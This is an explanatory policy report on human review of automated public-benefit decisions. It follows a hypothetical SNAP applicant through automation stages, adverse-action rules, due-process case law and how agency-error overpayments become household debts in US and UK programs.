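# Human review of automated benefit decisions: adverse actions and approvals that can cause harm

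## How does a benefit program decide a case, and what can be automated?

Public benefit programs give money, food assistance or health coverage to people who meet conditions set by law. For each applicant, an agency makes a determination, a decision on whether the person is eligible and for how much. Software does a growing share of the work behind these decisions, and agencies use human review, a check by a person, to catch mistakes. They have mostly focused this review on decisions that go against the applicant. But the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) advised in its *Framework for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that a person should also be accountable for some approvals, because a mistaken approval can leave the recipient with a debt.

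USDA oversees the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy food. States run it under federal rules, and the federal government spent $102 billion on it in fiscal 2025, according to the trade publication Grocery Dive. Enrollment has dropped since Congress cut the program in July 2025. In an October 2026 letter attacking the cuts, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) put the loss at over five million people, citing the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research institute. USDA (2026) is reorganizing the branch in charge of SNAP, the Food and Nutrition Service, as the Food and Nutrition Administration.

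### One household's case

When a mother of two who works changing shifts at a warehouse applies for SNAP, her application is valid once it has a name, an address and a signature, according to the Food and Nutrition Service's *Scheduling the Interview*. If she is eligible, the state has 30 days from the day she files to get benefits to her, or 7 days if her household qualifies for expedited service.

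Automation can begin when the mother applies. An online form can skip questions that do not apply to her, and a bot can open her case. *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a Food and Nutrition Service memo to state agencies, gives a dozen or so examples of automation. In one, a New Mexico bot registers an application if the applicant is already in the state's eligibility system and leaves the others to an employee. When the mother uploads her pay stubs, optical character recognition (software that turns a picture of a document into text) can read them. Kentucky uses it to load such documents into the eligibility system, where a worker assigns them to a case.

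Next the agency compares her answers with other records. The federal rule in eCFR's *Program administration and personnel requirements* requires each state to ensure that nobody receives SNAP twice in one month, using at least names and Social Security numbers. A computer can run that match across the whole caseload. If it finds a second case under her Social Security number, the state must resolve the duplication before processing the application.

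A worker then interviews the applicant. USDA's *Core Requirements* reserve the interview and the eligibility decision for merit personnel, who are public employees the state hires under civil service rules. The federal rule allows a few exceptions, such as for disaster victims and households in rural Alaska. According to the Food and Nutrition Service's interview toolkit (2025), the worker goes through gaps in the application, clears up inconsistencies, looks for exemptions and lists the proofs still missing. To save time, states may concentrate on the items that seem to make an applicant ineligible. The short interview therefore tests a doubtful application better than one that looks fine, as the mother's would if software misread her pay stub in her favor.

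The eligibility system works out the amount. SNAP starts from a maximum benefit for the household's size and subtracts 30 percent of net income, meaning income after certain deductions:

monthly benefit = maximum benefit − 0.3 × net income

Suppose the misread stub leaves $400 of the mother's monthly net income out of the system. Her benefit is then $120 a month too high (0.3 × $400), or $1,440 over a year.

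The eligibility worker reviews the calculation and makes the determination. Software can prepare the determination or recommend a result, but the worker still has to certify the household. A worker who trusts the incorrect income figure will approve $120 too much without breaking any procedural rule.

The state then sends a notice and loads the benefits onto an electronic card, both of which software can do. Under the Code of Massachusetts Regulations, the 30-day limit covers the payment as well as the decision, and if the state is late, it owes an eligible household benefits back to the application date. Federal rules separate the staff who certify households from those who keep the data files and those who issue benefits. This guards against invented or altered records but does little about honest mistakes, because the data and issuance staff work from what the certification staff give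 them.

Some months later, the mother files a periodic report on whether her circumstances have changed. Bots in Illinois and New Mexico and a virtual phone agent in Kentucky automatically process reports of no change. A worker gets the case only if the report is incomplete or shows a change. In these states, her extra $120 would continue without a worker's review because she truthfully reported that nothing had changed.

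At renewal, or recertification, the state examines the case again. In Georgia, a bot fills in the data for some renewals and flags mismatches between the new application and the eligibility system. A worker then reviews the case and recertifies the household. This is when the missing income is likely to be found. Software can also start an adverse action (in short, a decision against the recipient). In Texas, a bot compares cases with death records. If the member of a one-person household is a perfect match, the bot updates the case so that a notice of adverse action goes to the household.

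If the mother disagrees with a decision to reduce or end her benefits, she can appeal. Software can retrieve the file and reconstruct the calculation, but USDA advised in 2024 that a person should consider the appeal from the first stage. Once the state finds the overpayment (money paid beyond what the rules allowed), it has to correct the error. Software can compute the debt and send the repayment letter.

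Other programs go through similar stages. Unemployment insurance pays people for a limited time after they lose a job. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes its two main questions as whether the claimant earned enough to qualify and whether they left the job through no fault of their own. Wage records can largely answer the first, but deciding fault often means weighing two accounts of the same departure. Medicaid, which states also run, is public health coverage for people with low incomes. In an ex parte renewal, the Medicaid agency renews coverage from data it already holds, without asking the recipient for a form. From 2027, Medicaid and SNAP will both have stricter work requirements and more frequent renewals. Allison Buffett of the Bipartisan Policy Center told Axios that some of that work is going to AI instead of government staff (*States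 are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*).

### What kind of software, and how much it settles

The bots in the SNAP examples are rules-based automation. People write the rules, and the software applies them to structured data with no discretion. In machine learning, engineers train a model on past data, and it learns patterns that nobody wrote down, such as which claims resemble earlier fraud. Generative AI is machine learning that produces new material, such as a summary of a case file or a reply to an applicant's question. Axios reported that New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini, a generative model, to simplify how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim.

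A system's complexity is a poor guide to how much of a case it decides. The Illinois bot is simple, but when it processes a no-change report, no employee makes a decision about that household. A generative model may be far more complex but only summarize a file for a worker. This matters for policy because USDA excluded purely rules-based tools from its 2024 framework, though it strongly encouraged states to apply the same principles to them.

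Whether software advises on a case or decides it matters to the household. Martin and colleagues rank possible uses of software in unemployment insurance by how much they are likely to influence the outcome. At the low end, software collects documents into one file or reads and translates them. Further up, it checks draft decisions for errors, groups similar cases or flags a claim as suspected fraud. Near the top, it makes a preliminary decision that an adjudicator reviews, and at the top it decides the claim without review.

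Martin and colleagues disagree with federal agencies about where heavy safeguards should begin. In 2024, USDA and the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS 2024) put tools that recommend eligibility decisions in the same high-risk class as tools that make and enact them. Martin and colleagues want scrutiny to increase with a tool's autonomy, and they fear that uniform requirements would block harmless tools in systems that badly need help. States paid 97 percent of unemployment applications on time before the COVID-19 pandemic and fewer than 60 percent when claims surged. Slow processing left many claimants waiting, but these figures don't show that AI would have prevented the delays.

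The argument for treating advice almost like a decision rests on automation bias, the tendency to favor a system's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. Martin and colleagues also accept that this bias is a danger. HHS warned about workplaces that set too fast a pace for meaningful review or penalize employees who question the output. In such a workplace, a recommendation is effectively a decision. An agency therefore cannot tell from the software's design alone whether it advises or decides, because that depends partly on the working conditions of the person who receives the advice.

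Uses at the low end of the range also carry risk. HHS listed optical character recognition among the uses unlikely to affect anyone's rights, which seems right for most documents. But the misread pay stub enters the mother's case as a fact, and each later step relies on it. USDA also classed the technique as low-risk, but elsewhere in the same framework it set the condition that someone with program expertise should validate the result of converting scanned documents.

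### Three forms of human review

An agency that promises human review may mean any of three arrangements, and they protect people to very different degrees.

Human sign-off means that a person with the authority to change an individual decision approves it before it takes effect. USDA advised that a case worker should review and approve each recommended denial, rather than just monitor that a batch of eligibility assessments ran. USDA also wanted reviewers to have a manageable workload and to know how to calculate a benefit without the tool. In the mother's case, a proper sign-off would mean that the worker opens the pay stub and compares it with the income in the system. If the worker only clicks "approve", the sign-off is a formality, but the case record may look the same.

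In a sample review, officials check some decisions after they have taken effect. SNAP has done this for years under the name of quality control. According to Fox 5 NY's *USDA: FY25 state payment error rates for SNAP benefits*, states review about 50,000 household files a year, and USDA reviews about half of those again. When a state finds an error in a sampled case, it has to reimburse the household or recoup the money. For other households, the review only yields an estimate of how often errors occur and possibly a clue to the cause. If the mother's file is not in the sample, her overpayment continues unless officials trace a pattern of misread stubs and go back through the other cases. Martin and colleagues recommend a similar routine for AI, which they call "human alongside the loop," in which the agency regularly checks a random sample of outputs.

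Review on appeal begins when the person affected objects. It can be thorough, because the reviewer looks at one case and has the applicant's own account, but it covers only cases where the person knows something is wrong and has a reason to complain.

### Right and wrong, approved and denied

A determination can turn out in four ways.

| Result | What happened | Who usually notices an error |
|---|---|---|
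| Right approval | An eligible household gets the correct amount | There is no error |
| Wrong approval | An ineligible household gets a benefit, or a household gets too much | The agency, often months later, through a record match, a renewal or a sample |
| Right denial | An ineligible household gets nothing | There is no error, though the household may still appeal |
| Wrong denial | An eligible household gets nothing | The household, as soon as the notice comes or the money fails to, if it knows enough to object |

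Approving a household for too little has the same effect as wrongly denying part of its benefit. Wrongly suspending or ending a benefit also counts as a wrong denial.

USDA tracks approvals and denials with separate measures. For households that received SNAP, the payment error rate measures the share of benefit dollars paid above or below the correct amount. USDA (2026) put it at 10.62 percent for fiscal 2025, or $10.1 billion. That total includes both overpayments and underpayments, so it overstates the money in wrong approvals. For denials, terminations and suspensions, the Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* gives a national error rate of 44.5 percent for fiscal 2023. This rate counts a late or unclear notice as an error even when the decision was correct, which is why most of it falls outside the table's definition of wrong denial. Reviewers found the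 decision itself inaccurate in 17 percent of cases. The agency's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) reports a similar overall rate of 43.81 percent, with a range from 7.07 percent in South Dakota to 82.30 percent in Georgia. The payment and denial figures are not directly comparable because one counts dollars and the other counts cases.

Still, 17 percent is a lot of wrong decisions. A family that has lost its food money at least has reason to ask why, while nothing would prompt the mother with the misread pay stub to question her approval. Federal rules offer sample wording that states can translate for an approval notice: "Your application for SNAP benefits has been approved in the amount stated above." She would get the same sentence whether the amount was correct or $120 too high. She has answered every question honestly, her card works at the supermarket,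 and she has no easy way to check the calculation.

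## What makes a decision an adverse action?

In ordinary speech, an adverse action is a decision that goes against someone, but the legal definition is narrower. That definition determines whether the person gets a warning, whether the agency has to give reasons and whether payments continue during an appeal. SNAP, Medicaid and Social Security each define differently which decisions trigger these protections.

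### What the rules cover

SNAP's rule concerns benefits that a household already has. The federal regulation *Notice of adverse action* (eCFR) requires a state to notify a household before "any action to reduce or terminate" its benefits within the certification period. The certification period is the fixed time, usually no more than a year, for which the state has approved the household. The state must mail the notice at least 10 days before the change takes effect. The notice must explain the proposed change, the reason for it, and the right to a fair hearing, in which an impartial official reviews the case. It must also explain that benefits can continue until the hearing decision, but that the household will have to repay the excess if it loses.

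The state can give less warning if the household has reported, in a signed written statement, all the information the cut is based on. It sends no individual notice for some changes that affect the whole caseload, or when it has reliable information that everyone in the household has died. Texas's death-record bot, however, does trigger a notice, so a living person whom the bot has mistaken for a dead one has a chance to object.

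A first-time denial falls outside this rule because the applicant has no benefits to reduce and no certification period. The certification rules in the eCFR instead require a notice of denial, which explains the reason and the right to a hearing. A rejected applicant can appeal but gets no food benefits while waiting. However, when a state claims an overpayment back from a household, the same rules require it to send a notice of adverse action once, unless a hearing has already settled the amount.

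Medicaid uses the word "action". In eCFR's *Fair Hearings for Applicants and Beneficiaries*, it covers ending, suspending or reducing a person's eligibility or services, raising what they have to pay, and certain nursing home decisions. The definition does not mention first-time denials or findings of overpayment. For applicants, other parts of the same rules largely make up for this omission. The agency must tell them about their hearing rights when it denies a claim, and it must offer a hearing to anyone who believes it wrongly denied the claim or failed to act on it promptly. Medicaid's terms are also inconsistent, since the rule on eligibility notices in the Code of Federal Regulations lists a denial as an adverse action.

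Under Social Security, the federal insurance program for retirement, survivors and disability, awards and refusals of benefits are both "initial determinations." The Social Security Administration's *Administrative actions that are initial determinations* lists decisions of this kind, which a person can appeal within the agency and then in court. They include whether someone is entitled to benefits, how much they get, whether the agency overpaid them and whether they must repay the overpayment. The agency must state the important facts and its reasons in each one.

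| Decision | SNAP adverse action? | Medicaid "action"? | Social Security initial determination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut during the benefit period | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| First-time denial | No, but the applicant gets a denial notice and can request a hearing | No, though the rule on eligibility notices calls it adverse | Yes |
| Finding of an overpayment | Yes, under the rule on claims | Not listed | Yes |
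| Approval | No, but the household can request a hearing | No, but the notice must explain any right to appeal | Yes |

Social Security's list shows that an agency can give reasons for a decision and allow an appeal without first classifying the decision as favorable or unfavorable. But the list does not require a second person to review the file before payment.

### Why protection concentrates on cuts

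Much of the protection goes back to *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a lawsuit by New York welfare recipients. Officials there could end a family's aid after an informal review and hold a full hearing only afterwards. In 1970, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this violated the Due Process Clause, which requires government to follow a fair procedure before it takes someone's life, liberty or property. Officials had to hold a hearing before they stopped the aid.

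The agency had to give recipients timely notice with detailed reasons. At the hearing, which did not have to resemble a trial, recipients had to be able to present their case in person and confront the witnesses against them. They could bring a lawyer, though the state did not have to supply one. The decision-maker had to be impartial and state the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind it.

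Timing was central to *Goldberg* because the recipients had nothing to live on while they waited for a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted the lower court's view that it was unconscionable to cut off a destitute person in the face of "brutal need" without some prior hearing. Winning six months later would restore the money but would not make up for missed meals or a lost apartment. Medicaid's rules still cite *Goldberg* by name and require state hearing systems to meet its standards.

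Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court set out a more flexible test. Social Security had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without a hearing beforehand. To decide how much procedure the Constitution required, the Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest, meaning what the person stands to lose;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and the probable value of extra safeguards;
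- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

The Court ruled against Eldridge. It reasoned that disability insurance, unlike welfare, does not depend on financial need, that written medical reports can settle most disability questions, and that hearings before every cutoff would be expensive. He could also get full back pay if he won later. Justice William Brennan dissented, noting that the Eldridge family had already lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession.

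Suppose a record match attributes another person's wages to the warehouse worker with two children, and the state proposes to end her SNAP benefits. Her interest is in having food this month. The risk of error is substantial, and a hearing would probably expose an error, since she can show where she works. The state would have to pay for the hearing and for her benefits in the meantime, and it might never recover some of those benefits if she turned out to be ineligible. As in *Goldberg*, there is a strong case for holding the hearing before her benefits end.

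The actual mistake in her case is a misread pay stub that makes her benefit $120 a month too high. A court would probably not weigh the factors here, because they determine how much procedure is due when the government takes something away, and the approval gives her money. If the state later claims the money back, she gets notice and the chance of a hearing then, and a court could well find that sufficient.

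The factors still help in thinking about the approval. She has an interest in avoiding a debt that could reach $1,440 after a year. A hearing would do little to reduce the risk because neither side yet knows there is anything to dispute. The useful safeguard is for the reviewer to check the pay stub before signing off. The government shares her interest in getting the amount right, since it pays for the mistake, but each check takes staff time and can delay food for households whose approvals are correct. The factors therefore support a quick look at the evidence much more than a *Goldberg* hearing.

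Constitutional protection is less certain for applicants than for people already receiving benefits. In *Lyng v. Payne* (1986), the Supreme Court noted that it had never held that applicants have a property right under the Due Process Clause, though lower courts have often held that they do. This uncertainty helps explain why the strongest safeguards, advance warning and continued payment, go to recipients, while applicants rely mainly on statutes and regulations for their hearings.

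### Verifying a computer match

Congress added a safeguard for automated evidence in the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988. The Act covers many comparisons of computer records that involve federal data, such as a check of a state's benefit rolls against a federal agency's files. An agency may not suspend, reduce, end or finally deny someone's benefit because of such a match until it has independently verified the information. It must also tell the person what it found and allow time to contest it. Unlike SNAP's notice rule, the Act protects applicants as well as current recipients.

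To verify a match, the agency must confirm the specific facts behind it. If the match shows money in a bank account, for example, the agency must establish how much there was, when the person had it and whether they could use it for themselves. A woman may have her name on her elderly father's account only to pay his bills. Some information about benefits that another agency has paid is exempt from verification if an oversight board inside the agency has high confidence in the data. The Act does not expressly require a human to do the verifying.

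The duty begins only when an agency wants to act against someone. If a match wrongly adds $400 to the mother's monthly income, the agency has to investigate before it cuts her benefit. But the Act doesn't require the state to check further before approving her if the match misses $400 that she earns, perhaps because an employer mistyped her Social Security number.

Benefit rules sometimes require closer checks of favorable changes than unfavorable ones. SNAP lets older and disabled people deduct some medical costs from their income. When such a household voluntarily reports a change in these costs during its certification period, the rules in the eCFR require the state to verify the change if it would raise the benefit. If the change would lower the benefit, the state acts without requiring proof. The check is meant to protect public money from a household's unverified claim, not from the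 agency's own mistakes.

### Cases near the boundary

An approval can look like good news to a household even when the benefit is too low. Suppose the software had read $400 too much on the mother's pay stub instead of $400 too little. She would lose $120 a month and receive an ordinary approval notice. SNAP's hearing rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2025) would let her dispute her current benefit at any time in the certification period. If the state found the mistake itself, it would have to restore the missing money without waiting for her to ask, though generally for no more than 12 months back.

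She would have difficulty finding out, because an approval notice must give the amount, the dates and the right to a hearing, but it doesn't have to show the calculation. There is an exception for people with irregular pay like hers. If the state averages her income, it must tell her the figure it used, and she could compare that with her pay stubs.

Many more people receive procedural denials, in which the agency refuses or closes a case over a missing form, document or interview without finding the person ineligible. In SNAP, a new applicant who misses a step gets a denial notice, which the adverse-action rule doesn't cover. A household that misses a step at renewal usually loses its benefits because the certification period runs out. It can request a hearing, but its right to continued benefits ends with the period. If it completes the step within 30 days after the period ends, the state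 must reopen the case but pays benefits only from the day the household completed the step. Medicaid gives more warning. The eCFR defines "procedural disenrollment" as a termination, after advance notice, for reasons unrelated to whether the person qualifies.

Procedural denials can be very common. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* (2026) summarizes a study by Jason Cook, Elizabeth Cox and Chloe East of about a decade of one state's administrative records. The state denied nearly two in three new applications. It denied 35 percent of all new applications for procedural reasons, almost as many as it approved. At renewal, it denied two in five households, and more than 80 percent of those denials, or 32 percent of all renewals, were procedural.

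Administrative records are good evidence of what the state did and the reason it recorded, but weaker evidence of how many eligible people were denied benefits. Some applicants may have dropped their applications because they no longer needed help or expected a refusal. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities points out that people without earnings had the same high rates of procedural denial at renewal, although their low incomes make it very likely they still qualified. This suggests that many of these denials affected eligible households. But the data come from a single state, so 35 percent is not a national rate.

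The same study found that the state denied 65 percent of applications when work requirements were in force and 60 percent when it had waived them. Procedural denials accounted for the entire difference, as one would expect if more paperwork leads applicants to miss more steps. However, different kinds of people may have applied in the two periods, because states have often obtained waivers when jobs were scarce.

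These figures also show why it matters how long an approval lasts. SNAP rules tell states to assign the longest certification period that a household's circumstances allow. For households with unstable circumstances it can be as short as three months, and for those likely to become ineligible soon it can be one or two. The household experiences a three-month approval as a favorable decision, yet it will have to prove its case again much sooner than one with a 12-month approval. If a household faced a 32 percent risk of procedural denial at each of two renewals, and the risks were independent, its chance of at least one such denial would be

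1 − (0.68 × 0.68) = 0.54, or 54 percent.

With a single renewal, it would be 32 percent. The calculation probably overstates the difference, because people who manage the first renewal are more likely to manage the second.

States generally may not shorten a SNAP certification period once it has begun, but they can obtain waivers. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Waivers of 7 CFR 273.10(f)(4)* (2006) dropped an earlier condition that states using such a waiver always send a notice of adverse action. The memo mainly concerned shortening the period for households that the same agency had just approved for Medicaid or cash assistance, so that all their benefits would come up for renewal together. If the SNAP amount stayed the same or rose, an ordinary notice with the new amount and dates was enough. Arthur T. Foley, the official who signed the memo, argued that this would not add to the household's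 burden because one interview could serve all the programs. He has a fair point about the interview, but the household still loses months of approved eligibility and may lose several benefits at once if the joint renewal goes wrong.

If software flags a claim as possible fraud and the agency holds the payment while it investigates, the household may fall behind on rent before there is any decision to appeal. The Social Security Administration's *Administrative actions that are not initial determinations* includes suspending benefits during an investigation into whether a disability has ended. The agency may review that suspension, but the recipient cannot challenge it through the formal appeals process or in court.

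Medicaid treats a suspension of eligibility as an action, so the recipient normally gets 10 days' notice. If the agency has evidence of probable fraud, it can shorten the notice to five days, but it should first check the facts with a second source if possible. Medicaid's right to a hearing over delays is more useful to a new applicant whose claim is held up by a flag, because it applies even if the agency never makes a decision.

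Sometimes the system fails to act. Suppose the mother reports that her hours have dropped, but the software stores the report without creating a task for a worker. Her benefit stays too low, and no notice goes out because nobody has acted. *Fair Hearings*, from Nebraska's Department of Health and Human Services, covers this by allowing appeals over "any action or inaction" that affects a household's participation. The federal SNAP rule refers only to an action, but it also lets a household request a hearing over any loss of benefits in the previous 90 days.

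In another USDA memo, Foley considered a state that instructed its computer on the last permitted day to produce a notice of adverse action, then mailed the notice the next day. He concluded that the state had missed the deadline, because a notice still inside the agency has not reached anybody.

The same silent failure can also help a household at first. If the mother reports a raise and the software loses the report, her benefit stays too high. Because she reported the raise, she may reasonably assume the agency considered it and decided not to change her payment.

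### Direction today, cost later

A decision counts as an adverse action if it goes against the person on the day the agency makes it. This test suits cases like a family about to lose its food benefits, where the harm would begin at once and a warning can still prevent it. It works badly when the harm comes later, because it ignores how large a mistake could be.

Suppose a state cuts one household's SNAP by $10 a month and approves a mother in another household for $120 a month too much. Over a year, the cut costs the first household $120, while the mother builds up an overpayment of $1,440. The state must give the first household 10 days' warning, a reason and the chance to keep its benefits during an appeal. It has to tell the mother only the amount of her benefit and its start and end dates, and doesn't have to show her how it arrived at its figures until it sends a notice claiming the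 money back.

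## How can an approval harm the person who receives it?

An approval that is too generous usually harms the recipient by creating a debt. The household spends the extra money, the agency discovers the mistake months later, and the household repays the money out of a smaller benefit. In SNAP, households owe the money even if they reported everything correctly and the agency made the mistake.

### From a misread pay stub to a debt

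Suppose the mother with the misread pay stub should get $300 a month. Because the software missed $400 of her net income, the state approves her for $420. She spends the full amount on groceries each month from January to September. That month, the state compares its cases with employers' wage reports, and a worker confirms that she earns more than the system shows.

The state sends her a notice of adverse action and lowers her benefit to $300 from October. It also adds up what it has overpaid:

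9 months × ($420 − $300) = $1,080

Under the claims rules in the eCFR, this is an agency error claim because the state's action caused the overpayment. The state normally has until the end of the following quarter, here December, to establish the claim by sending a demand letter. In the letter, the state must give the amount, the reason, the months concerned and the calculation. It must also tell her that she may copy the records and has 90 days to request a fair hearing.

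A hearing could show that the state got the amount wrong or never overpaid the recipient at all. It would not normally cancel the debt just because the state was at fault, since the rules require states to collect overpayments caused by their own errors too.

While she is still on SNAP, the state collects by reducing her monthly benefit. For an honest mistake by either side, it may take 10 percent of the benefit or $10, whichever is more. Ten percent of $300 is $30, so if her benefit stays the same, repayment takes

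$1,080 ÷ $30 = 36 months

If the reductions begin in January, she will finish repaying the state almost four years after it first overpaid her. Until then, she will have $270 a month for food, $150 less than the $420 she had believed was correct.

The extra $1,080 in food benefits helped her family, so giving up the same amount later is less harmful than simply losing it. But she didn't know she was borrowing. If she had known that her benefit was $300, she might have taken another shift or gone to a food pantry. Now she has to live for three years on less than the formula allows a household with her income, whatever happens to her hours or her rent.

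The 10 percent limit also applies only while she is in the program. If a raise takes her off SNAP, the state can demand the balance or agree on installments. If she misses the due date, the claim becomes delinquent. After 180 days the state must refer it to the Treasury Offset Program, through which the federal government withholds tax refunds and other payments to collect debts. The state can also garnish her wages.

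States established about 383,000 new claims in fiscal 2023, worth $543.2 million and averaging $1,417, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service. They collected $388.9 million on new and old claims, including $174.4 million by reducing benefits and $167.7 million through the Treasury program. About 170,000 of the new claims were for agency errors, worth some $99 million. California accounted for more than three-quarters of those, averaging only about $410. In the rest of the country, agency errors made up about a quarter of new claims and averaged about $1,180, a little more than the mother's debt.

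A wrong approval can leave a household in debt, though most overpayments probably never become debts. New claims against households in 2023 equaled about 0.5 percent of the $106.9 billion that SNAP issued that year, while the payment error rate for fiscal 2025, which includes underpayments, was above 10 percent.

### How SNAP treats the state's own mistakes

A state must calculate a claim back at least 12 months from the day it learns of the overpayment, but no more than six years. The mother's nine months fall within the 12-month minimum. If nobody had noticed for six years, the state could have claimed up to $8,640, which would take 24 years to repay at $30 a month. The limit for underpayments is generally 12 months.

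The amount the mother owes also depends on whom the state blames for the overpayment. SNAP deducts 20 percent of earnings when calculating net income, so the $400 missing from her net income corresponds to $500 in gross pay. The state applies this deduction in an agency error claim. If it decides that she failed to report the earnings on time, it doesn't apply the deduction, and her debt rises from $1,080 to $1,350 (0.3 × $500 × 9, leaving other deductions aside).

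States keep at least 20 percent of what they collect on household errors and nothing on agency errors. That gives them a financial reason to blame the household, though the national figures can't show whether they act on it. The mother's best evidence is the image of the pay stub in her case file, dated before the approval.

A state may reduce a claim if the household can't afford to pay it off within three years. The test is ability to pay, so it doesn't matter that the state was at fault. At $30 a month, the mother would finish in exactly three years, so the state could reasonably refuse. One more month of overpayment would have raised the debt to $1,200 and extended repayment to 40 months, and she might have qualified for a reduction.

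States may also drop claims of $125 or less, but under the standard federal threshold they can do so only if the household has left SNAP. So even if the state had found the mistake after one month, it would usually have had to claim $120 from the mother. Every adult who was in the household at the time is liable for the whole debt. If her sister lived and ate with the family that year, the state could pursue the sister too, even after she moved out.

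Households once had more protection from federal collection when the agency was at fault. USDA's *Food Stamp Program* (1995), published when SNAP still had that name, set out how to collect debts from federal tax refunds and salaries. It covered household errors and fraud but not agency errors. Congress removed the exception for agency errors in 1996, according to the legislative notes in PolicyRisk's *Disposition of Claims*, a copy of the statute on SNAP overpayments.

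Since 2008, the same statute has let the Secretary of Agriculture stop a state from collecting overpayments that a "major systemic error" caused in a substantial number of households. The Secretary then charges the state instead. A software error is more likely to qualify than a worker's carelessness, because software can misread thousands of pay stubs in the same way. But someone has to notice that the individual mistakes share a cause, and even then the Secretary may let the state collect.

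### Who pays for an agency's mistake in other programs

Unlike SNAP, Social Security offers honest recipients a waiver of recovery, which is a decision not to collect an overpayment. People can request one if the overpayment was not their fault and they cannot afford to repay it, according to the Social Security Administration (2025). The waiver matters because the agency itself causes many overpayments. IBTimes UK's *US Seniors Could Lose Half Their Social Security Cheques* cites a CBS News report that the agency's inspector general traced tens of thousands of overpayments in 2022 to the agency's own calculations.

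Social Security collects overpayments much faster than SNAP does from recipients who do nothing. In March 2025 the Social Security Administration announced that it would withhold 100 percent of the monthly benefit to recover new overpayments, up from 10 percent. The following month, its *Change to Title II Overpayment Default Benefit Withholding Rate to 50 Percent* lowered the rate to half. According to AARP, which represents older Americans, people have 90 days to appeal, request a waiver or ask for a lower rate before the withholding starts. A retiree on $1,600 a month who doesn't understand the letter would have to live on $800 until the agency recovered the money. The rate is still 10 percent in Supplemental Security Income, a separate program for older and disabled people with very little money.

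Most states can waive recovery of an unemployment insurance overpayment when the claimant was not at fault, usually only if repayment would cause hardship or be unfair. The tests differ by state, and claimants generally have to apply.

Health insurance subsidies have recently become riskier for recipients. People who buy coverage on a public marketplace can get a premium tax credit, which the government usually pays to their insurer in advance, based on their expected income. When they file their taxes, they compare these payments with the credit they qualified for and must repay any excess (IRS, 2025). Through tax year 2025, a cap limited how much people with incomes below four times the federal poverty line had to repay, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Technical Analysis of IRS Fact Sheet 2025-10* (2025). Congress has removed the cap for later years, so they will owe the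 full excess starting with their 2026 returns, filed in early 2027.

If a marketplace recorded a woman's income as lower than it was and paid her insurer $150 a month too much, she would owe $1,800 after a year, even though she never received the money herself. If she had known the real price of her plan, she could have chosen a cheaper one.

In the United Kingdom, whether the government can reclaim an overpayment caused by official error depends on the benefit. Housing benefit claimants can keep the money if they didn't contribute to the error and could not reasonably have realized that they were getting too much, according to the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG, 2026). CPAG says that under several other long-standing benefits, the government normally cannot recover an overpayment that was entirely its own fault. But under Universal Credit, now the main benefit for working-age people on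 low incomes, CPAG says the government can reclaim every overpayment, "regardless of how it was caused."

According to the legal information service Advicenow, a Universal Credit claimant can appeal against the decision that they were overpaid, or against the amount, but not against the decision to recover the money. The claimant can only ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for a waiver, which the housing charity Shelter describes as rare. ITV News' *The DWP is chasing the poorest for millions of pounds* (2023) reported that the DWP recorded 337,000 Universal Credit overpayments from official error in 2020/21 and waived 10.

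Few people seem to ask the DWP to waive repayment of overpaid benefits. The DWP agreed to 9 of 96 requests involving official error between February and December 2021, according to a government answer on Parallel Parliament. ITV News found that it granted 29 of 126 in the financial year ending in 2023. Nearly a quarter of requests succeeded that year, so the small number of requests probably limits waivers as much as the DWP's strictness does. Law Centre NI, which advises claimants in Northern Ireland, has published template letters to help more people apply.

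| Program | Does an honest recipient have to repay an agency's mistake? | Speed or limit of collection |
|---|---|---|
| SNAP | Yes, though the state may reduce a debt the household can't pay within three years | 10 percent of the benefit or $10 a month, whichever is more |
| Social Security | Yes, unless the agency grants a waiver | 50 percent of the benefit by default |
| Unemployment insurance | Depends on the state, and most allow waivers | Varies by state |
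| Premium tax credit | Yes | The full excess at tax time, with no cap from tax year 2026 |
| UK Universal Credit | Yes, unless the DWP uses its discretion | The DWP can lower or pause repayments in cases of hardship |
| UK housing benefit | No, if the recipient didn't contribute and couldn't reasonably have known | Nothing to collect if the recipient meets the test |

The mother would do best under the housing benefit rule because she sent in the right pay stub and had no reason to doubt the amount. A more detailed approval notice would help her catch the mistake early, but under this rule it would also make it harder for her to keep the money if she missed it.

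### Why asking the agency seldom helps

If the mother phoned the agency in March and a worker assured her that $420 was right, that assurance would rarely protect her under US law. The leading case is *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond*, a 1990 Supreme Court decision. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with a disability pension, wanted to take on extra work without losing the pension. He asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn, and it gave him out-of-date information. He relied on it, earned too much and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

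Richmond invoked estoppel, a principle that can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on. The Court ruled against him because the Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only as Congress has provided by law, and Congress had not provided a pension for people who earned as much as he did. If mistaken advice could create a right to payment, officials could in effect spend money that Congress had never approved.

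Richmond wanted money the government had not paid, whereas the mother would want to keep money she had already received. *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984) is closer to her case. A health care provider asked a Medicare contractor whether it could claim certain costs, and the contractor wrongly said yes. The Court let the government take the money back, partly because the provider had lost only money it should never have had. That reasoning is harder on a family that has spent the money on food than on an organization that can plan for a repayment.

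The Supreme Court has not ruled out estoppel against the government, but it has made it so hard to establish that a recipient's best hope is usually a statute. Congress can excuse honest people from repaying, as it did with Social Security's waiver. The SNAP statute also lets the Secretary of Agriculture waive claims and delegate that power to the states. The regulation, however, lets states use only the three-year test of ability to pay.

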